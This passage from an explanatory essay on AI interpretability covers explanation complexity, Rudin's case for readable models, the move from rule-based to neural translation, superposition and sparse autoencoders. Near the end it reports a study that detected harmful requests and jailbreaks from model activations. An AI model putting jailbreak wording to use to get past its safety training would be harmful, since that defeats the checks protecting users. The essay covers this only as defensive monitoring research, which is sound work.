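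The weakness of linear models is less serious than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can count quickly for a linear model if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the journal's formula, and can always get a good approximation quickly. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of multilayer networks. The team also found that, if an unproved assumption of complexity theory holds, the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

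All these results concern how hard the problems are for a computer in the worst case. The linear model with 10,000 inputs gets three "easy" verdicts out of four, though no person could keep all of it in mind. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability depend on people, and do not claim that theirs is the right one.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) later complicated this ranking in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* by asking which inputs a model needs across every possible case. For this question, the order of linear models and trees reverses again. A computer can easily find the smallest such set for a tree by comparing its leaves in pairs, but the problem is coNP-complete for a linear model. In the journal's formula, for example, the citation is worth one point, so it matters only if the other inputs can add up to exactly 4, as they do for a paper with a new result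 and nothing else. Checking whether some of a long list of numbers add up to a given total is a famously hard problem. The linear model is easier only when the task is to find the shortest reason for a single decision.

Combining models makes them harder to explain, but how many it takes depends on the type of model. Breiman gave his forest of a hundred trees an F for interpretability, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) confirms that large groups of voting trees are hard to explain, even if each tree is tiny. Several kinds of explanation remain easy to compute for a few trees, but two linear models are enough to make the problem intractable. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) found that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees. Decision sets are unordered collections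 of if-then rules, which are easy to read individually but interact with each other.

The most recent result applies to both glass and black boxes. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) relaxed the idea of a sufficient reason so that the chosen inputs only have to settle the decision with, say, 95 per cent probability. They also required that removing any input from the set would lower the probability below that figure. Finding such a set for a single decision is hard even for a decision tree, but finding one that works on average over a fixed collection of examples is easy for any model that runs reasonably fast, including a neural network. A program starts with all the inputs and repeatedly removes the one that matters least until it can remove no more. However, the guarantee covers only the examples in the collection, and a list of the inputs that matter on average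 would not explain why the Estonian network wrote "silver".

### Do people use clear models better?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how people use a model, which none of the work above observed. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. For some, the model had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it had eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction in almost every case, so that the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

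In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model priced ordinary flats better than the participants did. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-input model were the worst at guessing its predictions.

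The researchers invented the last flat in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the mistake less than people who saw a black box, even though seeing the weight might be expected to help them notice it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

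The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the strange flat, and the other two experiments fit this explanation. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, those with a clear model were no longer measurably worse at correcting its mistakes. In the final experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants with the clear model again did worse when there was no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference when there was one.

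The participants were members of the public working on one kind of task with one kind of model, and a surveyor might have spotted the problem with the bathrooms at once. The experiments also give some support to clear models. The weights distracted casual users, but they helped the researchers, who were looking for faults, to see that the model would overvalue bathrooms and to design the misleading flat. Even people looking for faults might have been confused by the eight-input model's negative weight for the total number of rooms. It was negative because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, much as in the formula with −50.

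### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes decisions and the troubleshooting of models. She thinks people who make such decisions should use models they can read, instead of a black box with an explanation added afterwards. She rejects the usual objection that readable models are generally less accurate, calling it a myth. She reproduces a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, and points out that the chart is not based on data.

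Her best-known example is a three-rule alternative to COMPAS, a risk score that courts use and whose formula is secret. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which uses far more factors.

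No one wrote the rules by hand. A program called CORELS found them by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Searching every possible list would take impossibly long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

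The comparison shows that the courts do not need a secret score, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and people could probably understand it if its owners published it. Her other evidence is more relevant. In a 2018 contest to predict whether borrowers would default, the organisers asked for a black box with explanations, but a readable model did just as well and won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods she tried differed in performance by at most one per cent on the same data. Interpreting the results and correcting the data helped far more, and a black box would have made this work harder.

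Rudin also suggests why readable models might often be accurate. A limited dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally good, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. The weights in the flat example were misleading because several formulas worked about equally well, but Rudin regards having many good models as an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that makes most sense. A surveyor would presumably reject the formula that subtracts 50 for every room. Rudin presents the argument as a hypothesis, and it does not guarantee a readable model for any particular problem.

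She acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies find it harder to charge for a short, simple rule. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make companies report how well readable models perform. Lipton is more worried about giving up accuracy. He warns that a transparent model may win doctors' trust in the short term but get in the way of better health care.

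The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Rudin limits her claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, meaning tables whose columns record things like age, debt or the number of past offences. She had not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her evidence dates from 2019 and earlier. She also grants that deep learning brings major gains on images. For image recognition, her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or the throat, with typical examples from its training. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The comparisons are part of the model's actual computation, but the layers of a deep network still produce them.

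### From tables to sentences

Rudin's argument depends on data arranged in columns with fixed meanings, which language lacks. In a credit table, the third column might always be the applicant's debt. In a text, the third word can be anything, and its meaning depends on the words around it. An engineer could give a linear model some context by making every pair of neighbouring words a separate input. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 900 million possible pairs. To predict the next word, the model would need a weight for each combination of pair and next word, or 27 trillion weights. Each weight would have a plain meaning, such as how much "silver thread" raises the chance of "and", but no one could read them all. Two words of context would also be far too few to translate most sentences.

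It is also harder to tell whether a readable model is equally good when a task has many acceptable answers. A borrower either repays or does not, so researchers can compare two credit models on the same cases. But a sentence has many acceptable translations, and an open-ended request to a chatbot has even more acceptable answers. Researchers have still tried to build readable language models, but they cannot simply choose one from a set of short rule lists, as Rudin could for the Florida data. Her proposed ban could change credit scoring considerably, but it would not affect a translation system until somebody built a readable one that translated as well.

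## What changed when translation moved from rules and phrase tables to neural networks?

Engineers once built translation systems that people could partly read, then largely abandoned them because neural networks translated better. The older systems had separate parts, such as a dictionary or a model of word order, and people had decided what each part would do. The French sentence "Le chien noir dort" can illustrate how rule-based, phrase-based and neural systems differ. Word for word, it means "the dog black sleeps", but good English would be "The black dog is sleeping" or "The black dog sleeps", depending on the context.

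### Rules written by people

In the 1970s, most machine translation research concerned hand-written rules. Garg and Agarwal (2019), in *Machine Translation*, describe three designs. A direct system maps the source sentence straight onto the target sentence. A transfer system first analyses word forms and grammar. An interlingual system converts the sentence into an abstract representation that belongs to no language, then expresses it in the target language.

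A transfer system might translate "Le chien noir dort" as follows. Its dictionary lists "chien" as a noun meaning "dog", "noir" as an adjective meaning "black", and "dort" as a form of the verb "to sleep". Its French grammar groups the first three words together as the subject. A transfer rule swaps the noun and the adjective, and an English rule adds an "s" to the verb. The output is "The black dog sleeps".

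A person wrote each of these entries and rules, and the program can list the ones it used. The list fully explains why the program chose this translation and shows where to make changes. French uses the same present tense for "sleeps" and "is sleeping", so if users prefer "is sleeping", a linguist can add a rule.

Rule-based translation is difficult because it needs so many rules. Tan, Wang and colleagues write in *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) that languages are too irregular for manual rules to cover them. Even the rule for swapping noun and adjective needs exceptions, since "un homme grand" is a tall man but "un grand homme" is a great one. Rules also interact. "La petite brise la glace" can mean that the little girl breaks the ice or that the light breeze chills her, because "brise" and "glace" can each be a noun or a verb, and "la" can mean "the" or "her". Every dictionary entry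 is correct, yet the person who listed "brise" as a noun may never have thought of this sentence. The makers of a system with thousands of rules could therefore be surprised by its output, although they could find the cause afterwards by reading the rules.

### Phrases and a weighted sum

Statistical systems replaced most of the hand-written rules with counts. In 1990, a team at IBM reported the first experiments, on translation from French to English. According to Garg and Agarwal, 5 per cent of the output matched the expected translation exactly, and 48 per cent was acceptable if other reasonable translations counted. For a French sentence S, the system looked for the English sentence T with the highest value of

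P(T) × P(S | T)

A language model gives P(T), the probability of the English sentence on its own. A translation model gives P(S | T), the probability of the French sentence given the English one. This split is convenient, even though the second probability seems backwards for translating French into English. The language model gives ungrammatical English a low P(T), so the translation model only has to match the words.

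To estimate the translation model, a program went through a large collection of translated sentences and aligned their words. It might align "implemented" with the three French words "mis en application". Later systems worked with phrases of any length. Each entry in their phrase table held a French phrase, an English phrase and a score, such as "le chien", "the dog", 0.002. The language model was also built by counting, and often predicted each word from only the previous two.

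A reordering model lowered the score when the system translated the French phrases out of order. If the table has an entry for "chien noir", the dog sentence needs no reordering. If the system has to translate the words separately, it skips one word ahead to "noir", goes back two to "chien" and skips one again to "dort", for a total jump length of 4. A simple reordering model raises a fixed factor to the power of that total, so a factor of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. "The dog black sleeps" would avoid the penalty, but the language model would give it a very low probability.

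Engineers later combined these models in a weighted sum of logarithms, known as a log-linear model:

score = λ₁ log P(translation) + λ₂ log P(language) + λ₃ log P(reordering)

When all three weights are 1, the sum ranks sentences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would. Changing a weight changes how much its model affects the ranking.

Suppose the system has reached "The black dog" and can finish with "is sleeping" or "sleeps". In the training translations, "is sleeping" corresponds to "dort" 30 per cent of the time and "sleeps" 40 per cent of the time. The language model gives "is sleeping" a probability of 0.020 and "sleeps" 0.010. These numbers are invented. The word order is the same either way, so the reordering term makes no difference.

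| | "is sleeping" | "sleeps" |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of translation probability | −1.204 | −0.916 |
| Logarithm of language-model probability | −3.912 | −4.605 |
| Score with both weights at 1 | −5.12 | −5.52 |
| Score with language-model weight at 0.3 | −2.38 | −2.30 |

The higher score wins, so the system writes "is sleeping" if both weights are 1 and "sleeps" if the language model's weight is 0.3. Anyone can see why from the scores. "Sleeps" scores 0.29 higher in the phrase table, and "is sleeping" scores 0.69 higher in the language model, so the choice changes when the language model's weight falls below 0.29 / 0.69, or about 0.42. This explanation cannot misrepresent the system because it repeats the system's own calculation.

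The calculation explains little, however. The 0.30 summarises what translators did in other sentences, and the calculation does not take into account whether this dog is asleep now or sleeps a lot. Real systems also added up far more than three terms. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, recalls that they used a very large number of carefully engineered features. When features overlapped, their weights could mislead a reader, as the weight on rooms did in the formulas for the price of a flat.

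The systems were also too big to work through by hand. A phrase table could hold millions of entries, and ten million, printed fifty to a page, would fill 200,000 pages. A sentence of twenty words can be cut into phrases in 524,288 ways, before counting the possible translations and orderings of those phrases. In Lipton's terms, a phrase-based system was decomposable, since someone could state what each entry and each term meant, but not simulatable.

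### One network for the whole job

Neural networks entered translation as components of statistical systems. Stahlberg describes systems in which a network scored phrase pairs or English word sequences, while the rest of the weighted sum stayed the same. Someone inspecting such a system could still see how much each term contributed to a choice, but not why the network produced its score.

In 2014, researchers showed that a single network could translate a sentence without a phrase table or a weighted sum of separate models. Such a network is trained end to end, which means that the training program adjusts all the weights together to make the correct translations more probable. The earliest of these networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Attention, which lets the network draw on different source words for each word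 it produces, largely removed this limitation. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention throughout.

### Inside a transformer

Software first cuts the text into tokens. The usual method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent sequences, so the tokens need not correspond to units of meaning. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "shooting", which the method splits into "sho" and "oting". An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, which the network learned in training. The transformer adds information about each token's position, because attention alone does not account for their order.

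Attention moves information from one position to another. The network uses the vector at each position to compute three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It determines how much one position draws on another by multiplying the first position's query by the second's key, number by number, and adding up the products.

Suppose the network has written "The" and is working on the next word, with the query (2, 1). If the key of "noir" is (1, 1), their score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the keys of "le", "chien" and "dort" are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2), their scores are 0, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This gives "noir" 0.81, "chien" 0.11 and the other two words 0.04 each. The network adds up the four value vectors in these proportions, so most of the result comes from "noir". Real transformers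 scale the scores down before applying softmax, and each attention layer does this several times in parallel with different learned weights.

Attention weights look a little like the word alignments in statistical systems. Stahlberg gives an example from an earlier network with attention, which translated "history is a great teacher" into German. When it wrote "ist", nearly all its attention was on "is", although nobody had trained it to align words. The designers of the IBM models defined alignment and put it into the formula, whereas in the neural network it was a by-product of training, and attention weights are not guaranteed to always represent it.

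The neurons are in the MLP layer, which follows attention and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes the numbers in that position's vector as inputs, and the layer multiplies the neurons' activations by a second set of weights to produce a new vector. The standard version of the original transformer had 2,048 neurons in each of its twelve MLP layers, or 24,576 in total.

Neither attention nor an MLP layer replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its result to it, in what Tan and colleagues call a residual connection:

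y = x + f(x)

Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position. If the vector starts with 0.2 and −0.5 and the layer's result starts with 0.1 and 0.3, the new vector starts with 0.3 and −0.2. This running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, so later layers work with the combined results of all the earlier ones. The network has no separate channel for grammar or vocabulary.

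A translation transformer has two stacks of such layers. The encoder processes the French sentence, and its attention can run in both directions, so the vector for "chien" can include information from "noir" and "dort". The decoder produces the English one token at a time. It uses one kind of attention for the English words produced so far and another for the encoder's output.

To choose the next word, a final layer multiplies the numbers in the decoder's last vector by a set of weights for each word in the vocabulary and adds up the products. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If "is" scores 0.69 more than "sleeps", it is twice as probable. The formula is very close to that of the log-linear model, which also raises e to a weighted sum. But when the phrase-based system scored "is sleeping" 0.69 higher, a reader could trace the difference to counts of English word sequences.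 In a transformer whose vectors have 512 numbers, the same difference is a sum of 512 products, and none of the numbers in the vector has a label.

The translation also depends on how the software chooses words. Beam search, which statistical systems used too, keeps several of the best unfinished translations at each step. Suppose that after "The black dog" the word "is" has a probability of 0.50 and "sleeps" has 0.25, and that after "is" the words "sleeping" and "asleep" have 0.45 each. Software that always takes the most likely next word will write "is". But if a full stop is certain to follow each ending, beam search will write "sleeps", because "is sleeping" and "is asleep" each have an overall probability of only 0.225. It chooses "sleeps" partly because two other good endings, neither of which appears in the translation, split the probability between them.

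### Translation by language model

Large language models use only the decoder. The instruction to translate, the French sentence and the English translation form one sequence of tokens, and a single stack of layers predicts how it continues. No part of the network is reserved for French or for reading the source.

By 2025, most translation researchers had adopted language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest that drew 36 teams. Most used language models, while six mentioned using an encoder and a decoder. Systran, a company that first became known for rule-based translation, entered a language model it had trained further. The best system overall was Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

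Public services have moved the same way. In December 2025, Google began using Gemini for text in Google Translate. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) gives the example of the idiom "stole my thunder", which the service now translates into Spanish with a phrase about stealing the limelight. A phrase-based system would have needed an entry for that idiom, which an engineer could have looked up. The service handles about a trillion words a month, according to company figures in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026).

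Some developers train language models specifically for translation. *Hy-MT3* (2026) presents one from the Chinese company Tencent that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It averaged 88.5 out of 100 on Tencent's general translation tests, compared with 71.1 for Microsoft's translation service. The strongest general-purpose models scored higher, up to 94.1, when they wrote out their reasoning before translating. However, two language models assigned these scores, and one of them was also the top-scoring model.

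Other teams train nothing and rely on instructions. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had two general models translate each text and then asked each model seven times to translate it again "to make it better". Gemini 3.5 Flash then made 142 pairwise comparisons per text and picked the version with the best record. Systems like this have named parts again, a translator and a judge, and their instructions are in plain English. But the judge returned only the winner, without a reason. In a test on English-to-Chinese translations, swapping the order of the two versions changed its choice in 13.5 per cent of pairs. So an observer can tell which part made the final choice, but not why it chose that version.

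### What engineers gave up

Belinkov and colleagues contrast the modules of statistical systems with the single network of a neural system. Statistical systems had separate components for fluency, word choice, word order and word forms, along with many smaller features. In a neural system, it is not clear what role the network's components play or how they interact. They add that developers often have to work by trial and error.

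This affects how people correct mistakes. If a phrase table contains a bad entry, an engineer can delete it and know exactly what was removed. A network has no such entry, so developers usually train it further and check what else has changed. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for Cohere's translation model, which has 218 billion parameters. One round of training improved the model's accuracy overall but made its translations worse in several less common languages. The team blamed the language model that had graded the output, which was weak in those languages, and fixed the problem with another round of training.

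The evidence behind a translation has also become harder to trace. The scores in a phrase table came from sentences that people had translated, and an engineer could search for the sentences behind a given entry. Cohere used human translations only in the first of its five rounds of training. In the later rounds, its model learned mostly from texts that other models had translated, corrected and graded.

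Omissions are another example. The phrase-based formula includes every phrase of the source sentence, so a word could disappear only if a phrase-table entry left it out, and the record of the phrases used would show which entry. A neural network has no such requirement to account for every source word. When Tencent's team checked 5,000 translations by the previous version of its model, 21.2 per cent omitted or added something. The new version reduced that share by 74 per cent. The team notes that such errors can rarely be detected from the fluency of the text, and Colliander reports that experts similarly warn that mistakes become harder to find as the text sounds more natural.

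Even so, the older systems were never glass boxes in every sense. Nobody could hold a whole phrase table in mind, and the reasons people could find in it were often only counts. Neural systems overtook statistical ones within a few years, producing more fluent translations and better handling word forms and words that depend on each other across a long sentence. In the change, engineers mainly gave up decomposability and the partial decision rationales that came with it.

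A neural system still has parts, including attention layers, MLP layers and individual neurons, and anyone with the weights can list them. But nobody designed any of them to move adjectives or choose tenses. Training may have led some of them to perform such tasks, or it may have spread each task over thousands of neurons. Belinkov and colleagues therefore look for what they call post-hoc decomposability by examining a network after training to find out what its parts represent.

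## Why is a network's computation called distributed, and why does that make it hard to read?

A translation network could in principle have one neuron for dogs and another for the colour black, each active only when the text mentions its subject. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many things. Local representations are easier to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains, but Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed ones often make better use of the neurons.

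### Reading a word with shared neurons

One of their examples is a network that turns the spelling of a word into its meaning. Each neuron in the middle of the network responds to a set of words with similar spellings. Suppose that three of them respond to "cat":

| Spelling that activates the neuron | Words in its set |
|---|---|
| Begins with "ca" | cat, cap, can |
| Ends with "at" | cat, hat, mat |
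| "c", any letter, "t" | cat, cot, cut |

Each neuron supports every property of every word in its set, and the network accepts a property only if all the active neurons support it. All three support "purrs" because "cat" is in every set. The "ca" neuron supports "worn on the head" because its set includes "cap", and the "at" neuron supports it because its set includes "hat". The neuron for "c" and "t" doesn't support it, so the network rejects that property. The network thus gets the meaning of "cat" right without having a neuron for cats. Someone who studied only the "at" neuron would find it active for an animal, an item of clothing and a floor covering, and would learn little about how the network processes "cat".

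Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind, with twenty middle neurons, on twenty words. It produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. When they removed one middle neuron, the network usually made slightly more mistakes on several words instead of losing one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, it made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of a different word. In a local network, removing a neuron, now called ablation, would show directly what the neuron was for, but here it showed only that the neuron had contributed a little to several words.

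Representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons helps a network to generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights on all the neurons in the chimpanzee pattern. The pattern for gorillas shares many of those neurons, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. With one neuron per animal, the new fact would have no effect on gorillas unless the designers added an extra mechanism.

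### Spread, shared and layered

People who describe a network's computation as distributed may be making any of three claims, which have different consequences for a reader.

People who call a network's computation distributed may mean that the network spreads each concept over several neurons. This alone makes the network only slightly harder to read, because if ten neurons always became active together for dogs and did nothing else, a researcher could give the whole group one label.

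They may mean that concepts share neurons, as in the "at" example. This is a more serious problem because no single label fits a shared neuron, and grouping it with other neurons does not help if they also have several uses. The 1986 definition includes both spreading and sharing.

Or they may mean that the network carries out a single task over many layers. Even if every neuron had a plain meaning, reversing the word order to translate "chien noir" as "black dog" might take one step in the second layer and another in the fifth, and a reader would have to work out how the steps fit together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups that study the insides of networks, reports some evidence that even a single concept may extend across layers. It concludes that networks do not divide naturally into neurons,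 layers or attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer), since heads also have several uses. Researchers have since tried to follow computations from layer to layer with diagrams called attribution graphs, but they first need parts they can label.

### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. Some neurons in image networks respond to one clear thing, such as a curve or a dog's head, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that neurons this specific seem to be rare in language models. They explain this with the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether the text is in French, though they say they have no fully satisfactory definition.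 The network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, and when it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and only two neurons. Two activations specify an arrow on a flat sheet, so let the three features be arrows of length 1, at angles of 120 degrees to each other:

- A = (1, 0)
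- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's own numbers and adds up the products. It then replaces negative results with zero, using a function called ReLU. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the whole calculation is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists how active each feature is, W holds the three arrows, and b is a set of adjustable constants, all zero in this example.

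| Active features | Stored numbers | Result for A, B, C before ReLU | Result after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, so two neurons can represent three features. When two are active, each comes back at half its strength, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference. When all three are active, the arrows cancel out, and the result is the same as for an input with no active features.

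Whether the extra capacity is worth the interference depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is independently active in half of all inputs, four in seven inputs with an active feature have more than one. If each is active in only 1 per cent of inputs, that share falls to about one in a hundred. Most properties of text are similarly rare. For example, few sentences mention Lake Tanganyika, and fewer mention both the lake and credit scoring.

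Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see whether they would learn such arrangements. When features were active all the time, a network with two dimensions and five features kept only the two most important. When five equally important features were each active only 5 per cent of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Without ReLU, which removes negative interference, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. The researchers knew the true features because they had invented them, but they considered it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. In 2026, other researchers disputed how much superposition there is among the neurons of language models.

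If the hypothesis is right, it explains why a single activation can be so uninformative. In the example, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so the neuron has no good label, even though each of the three directions does. Demichelis's 0.42 at neuron 456 may likewise mean nothing alone but still be part of a meaningful direction. Large networks also have room for far more features than the example suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

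### Looking for the directions

Training does not produce a list of directions, so researchers have to find them afterwards. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that they train on the original network's activations.

They begin by running the language model on a large amount of text and recording the activations at one place, usually the residual stream after a particular layer. Each record is a vector x of perhaps several thousand numbers. The encoder, which is the first half of the autoencoder, turns x into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each entry in a dictionary of possible features. In the standard design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe,

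z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc holds the encoder's weights and the two b's are adjustable constants. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and each number in z determines how much of that direction goes into the sum. A training program adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

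L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The other term adds up the numbers in z and multiplies the total by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty for using the dictionary. A higher λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI preferred TopK, a version that drops the λ term, keeps the k largest numbers in z, and sets the rest to zero.

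Finally, a person or another language model reads the passages of text on which an entry is active and tries to describe what they have in common. Researchers call the entries latents, to avoid assuming that each one is a feature the model really uses. That assumption can fail even in the example with three arrows. If A and B are both active, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild this vector from its entries for A and B, each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. But the vector itself has length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare entry could use that entry for "A and B together" and reduce the penalty to λ. Minimizing the loss can therefore favor an entry for a feature that the network does not have.

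### What the dictionaries miss

One test of a dictionary is to replace the model's real activations with the rebuilt ones and let the model keep running. Gao and colleagues did this with a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's language model GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power. The same dictionary looks nearly perfect by another common measure, because it avoided 98.2 per cent of the damage caused by setting the residual stream's activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor copy scores well.

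Part of the loss may be random noise, but Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which researchers could predict much of the error from the original activations. This suggests that autoencoders systematically leave out some of what the model represents.

A larger dictionary makes a better copy, but its entries are often not basic. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 latents for the small language model GPT-2. Some latents from a larger dictionary improved the copy when added to a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others were combinations of entries that the smaller one already had. For example, a small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with six entries, for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, including "blue square",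 so that it can use one entry for each coloured shape instead of two. Leask and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting numbers. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 45 degrees of those of its counterpart in the other autoencoder. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of 131,000 latents were shared. With nine autoencoders for a smaller model, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in just one of them, and many of those had clear meanings. An older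 design with the λ term gave more consistent results than TopK.

More recent work makes this instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents which reappear from run to run account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents matter little individually, and many respond to rare details of spelling or wording. Together they often cover the same few dimensions in every run, but each autoencoder divides those dimensions differently. A researcher can therefore trust that the model represents something in those dimensions, even if the individual latents found there are unreliable.

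In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised the harder problem that the usual tests may not detect a bad dictionary. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, which would normally count as reasonably good. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

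The team then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some parts of the autoencoders held at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability when other software tried to describe their latents, against 0.90 for normal ones, and they worked about as well for editing the model's facts. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. The results do not prove that normal dictionaries are arbitrary, because the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. In one of them, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point.

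### Do the dictionaries help with real tasks?

A flawed dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to use sparse autoencoders to detect users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. They included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's safety training, and kept some back for the final test.

The competing method was a linear probe, a linear model trained on activations from labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single latent was enough to detect harmful requests, and a combination of about twenty did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Probes that used only the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information. The latents did help the team notice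 that harmful and harmless requests in its data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

This failure, along with similar ones elsewhere, persuaded the DeepMind team to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In one of those other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting faults in data. By December, the DeepMind team had turned from trying to reverse engineer models completely to narrower work that it could test on practical safety problems, as its leader Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

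Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the March results that the experiment did not test whether the dictionary was accurate. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not yield a better detector than a probe trained directly for the purpose. That seems right about the detectors, but it does not explain why the rebuilt activations had lost information. The probe also had an advantage that people often lack, since somebody had already decided what to look for and labelled thousands of examples. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on concepts that people already know but are especially good for discovering ones that they do not.

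### Concepts that have no name

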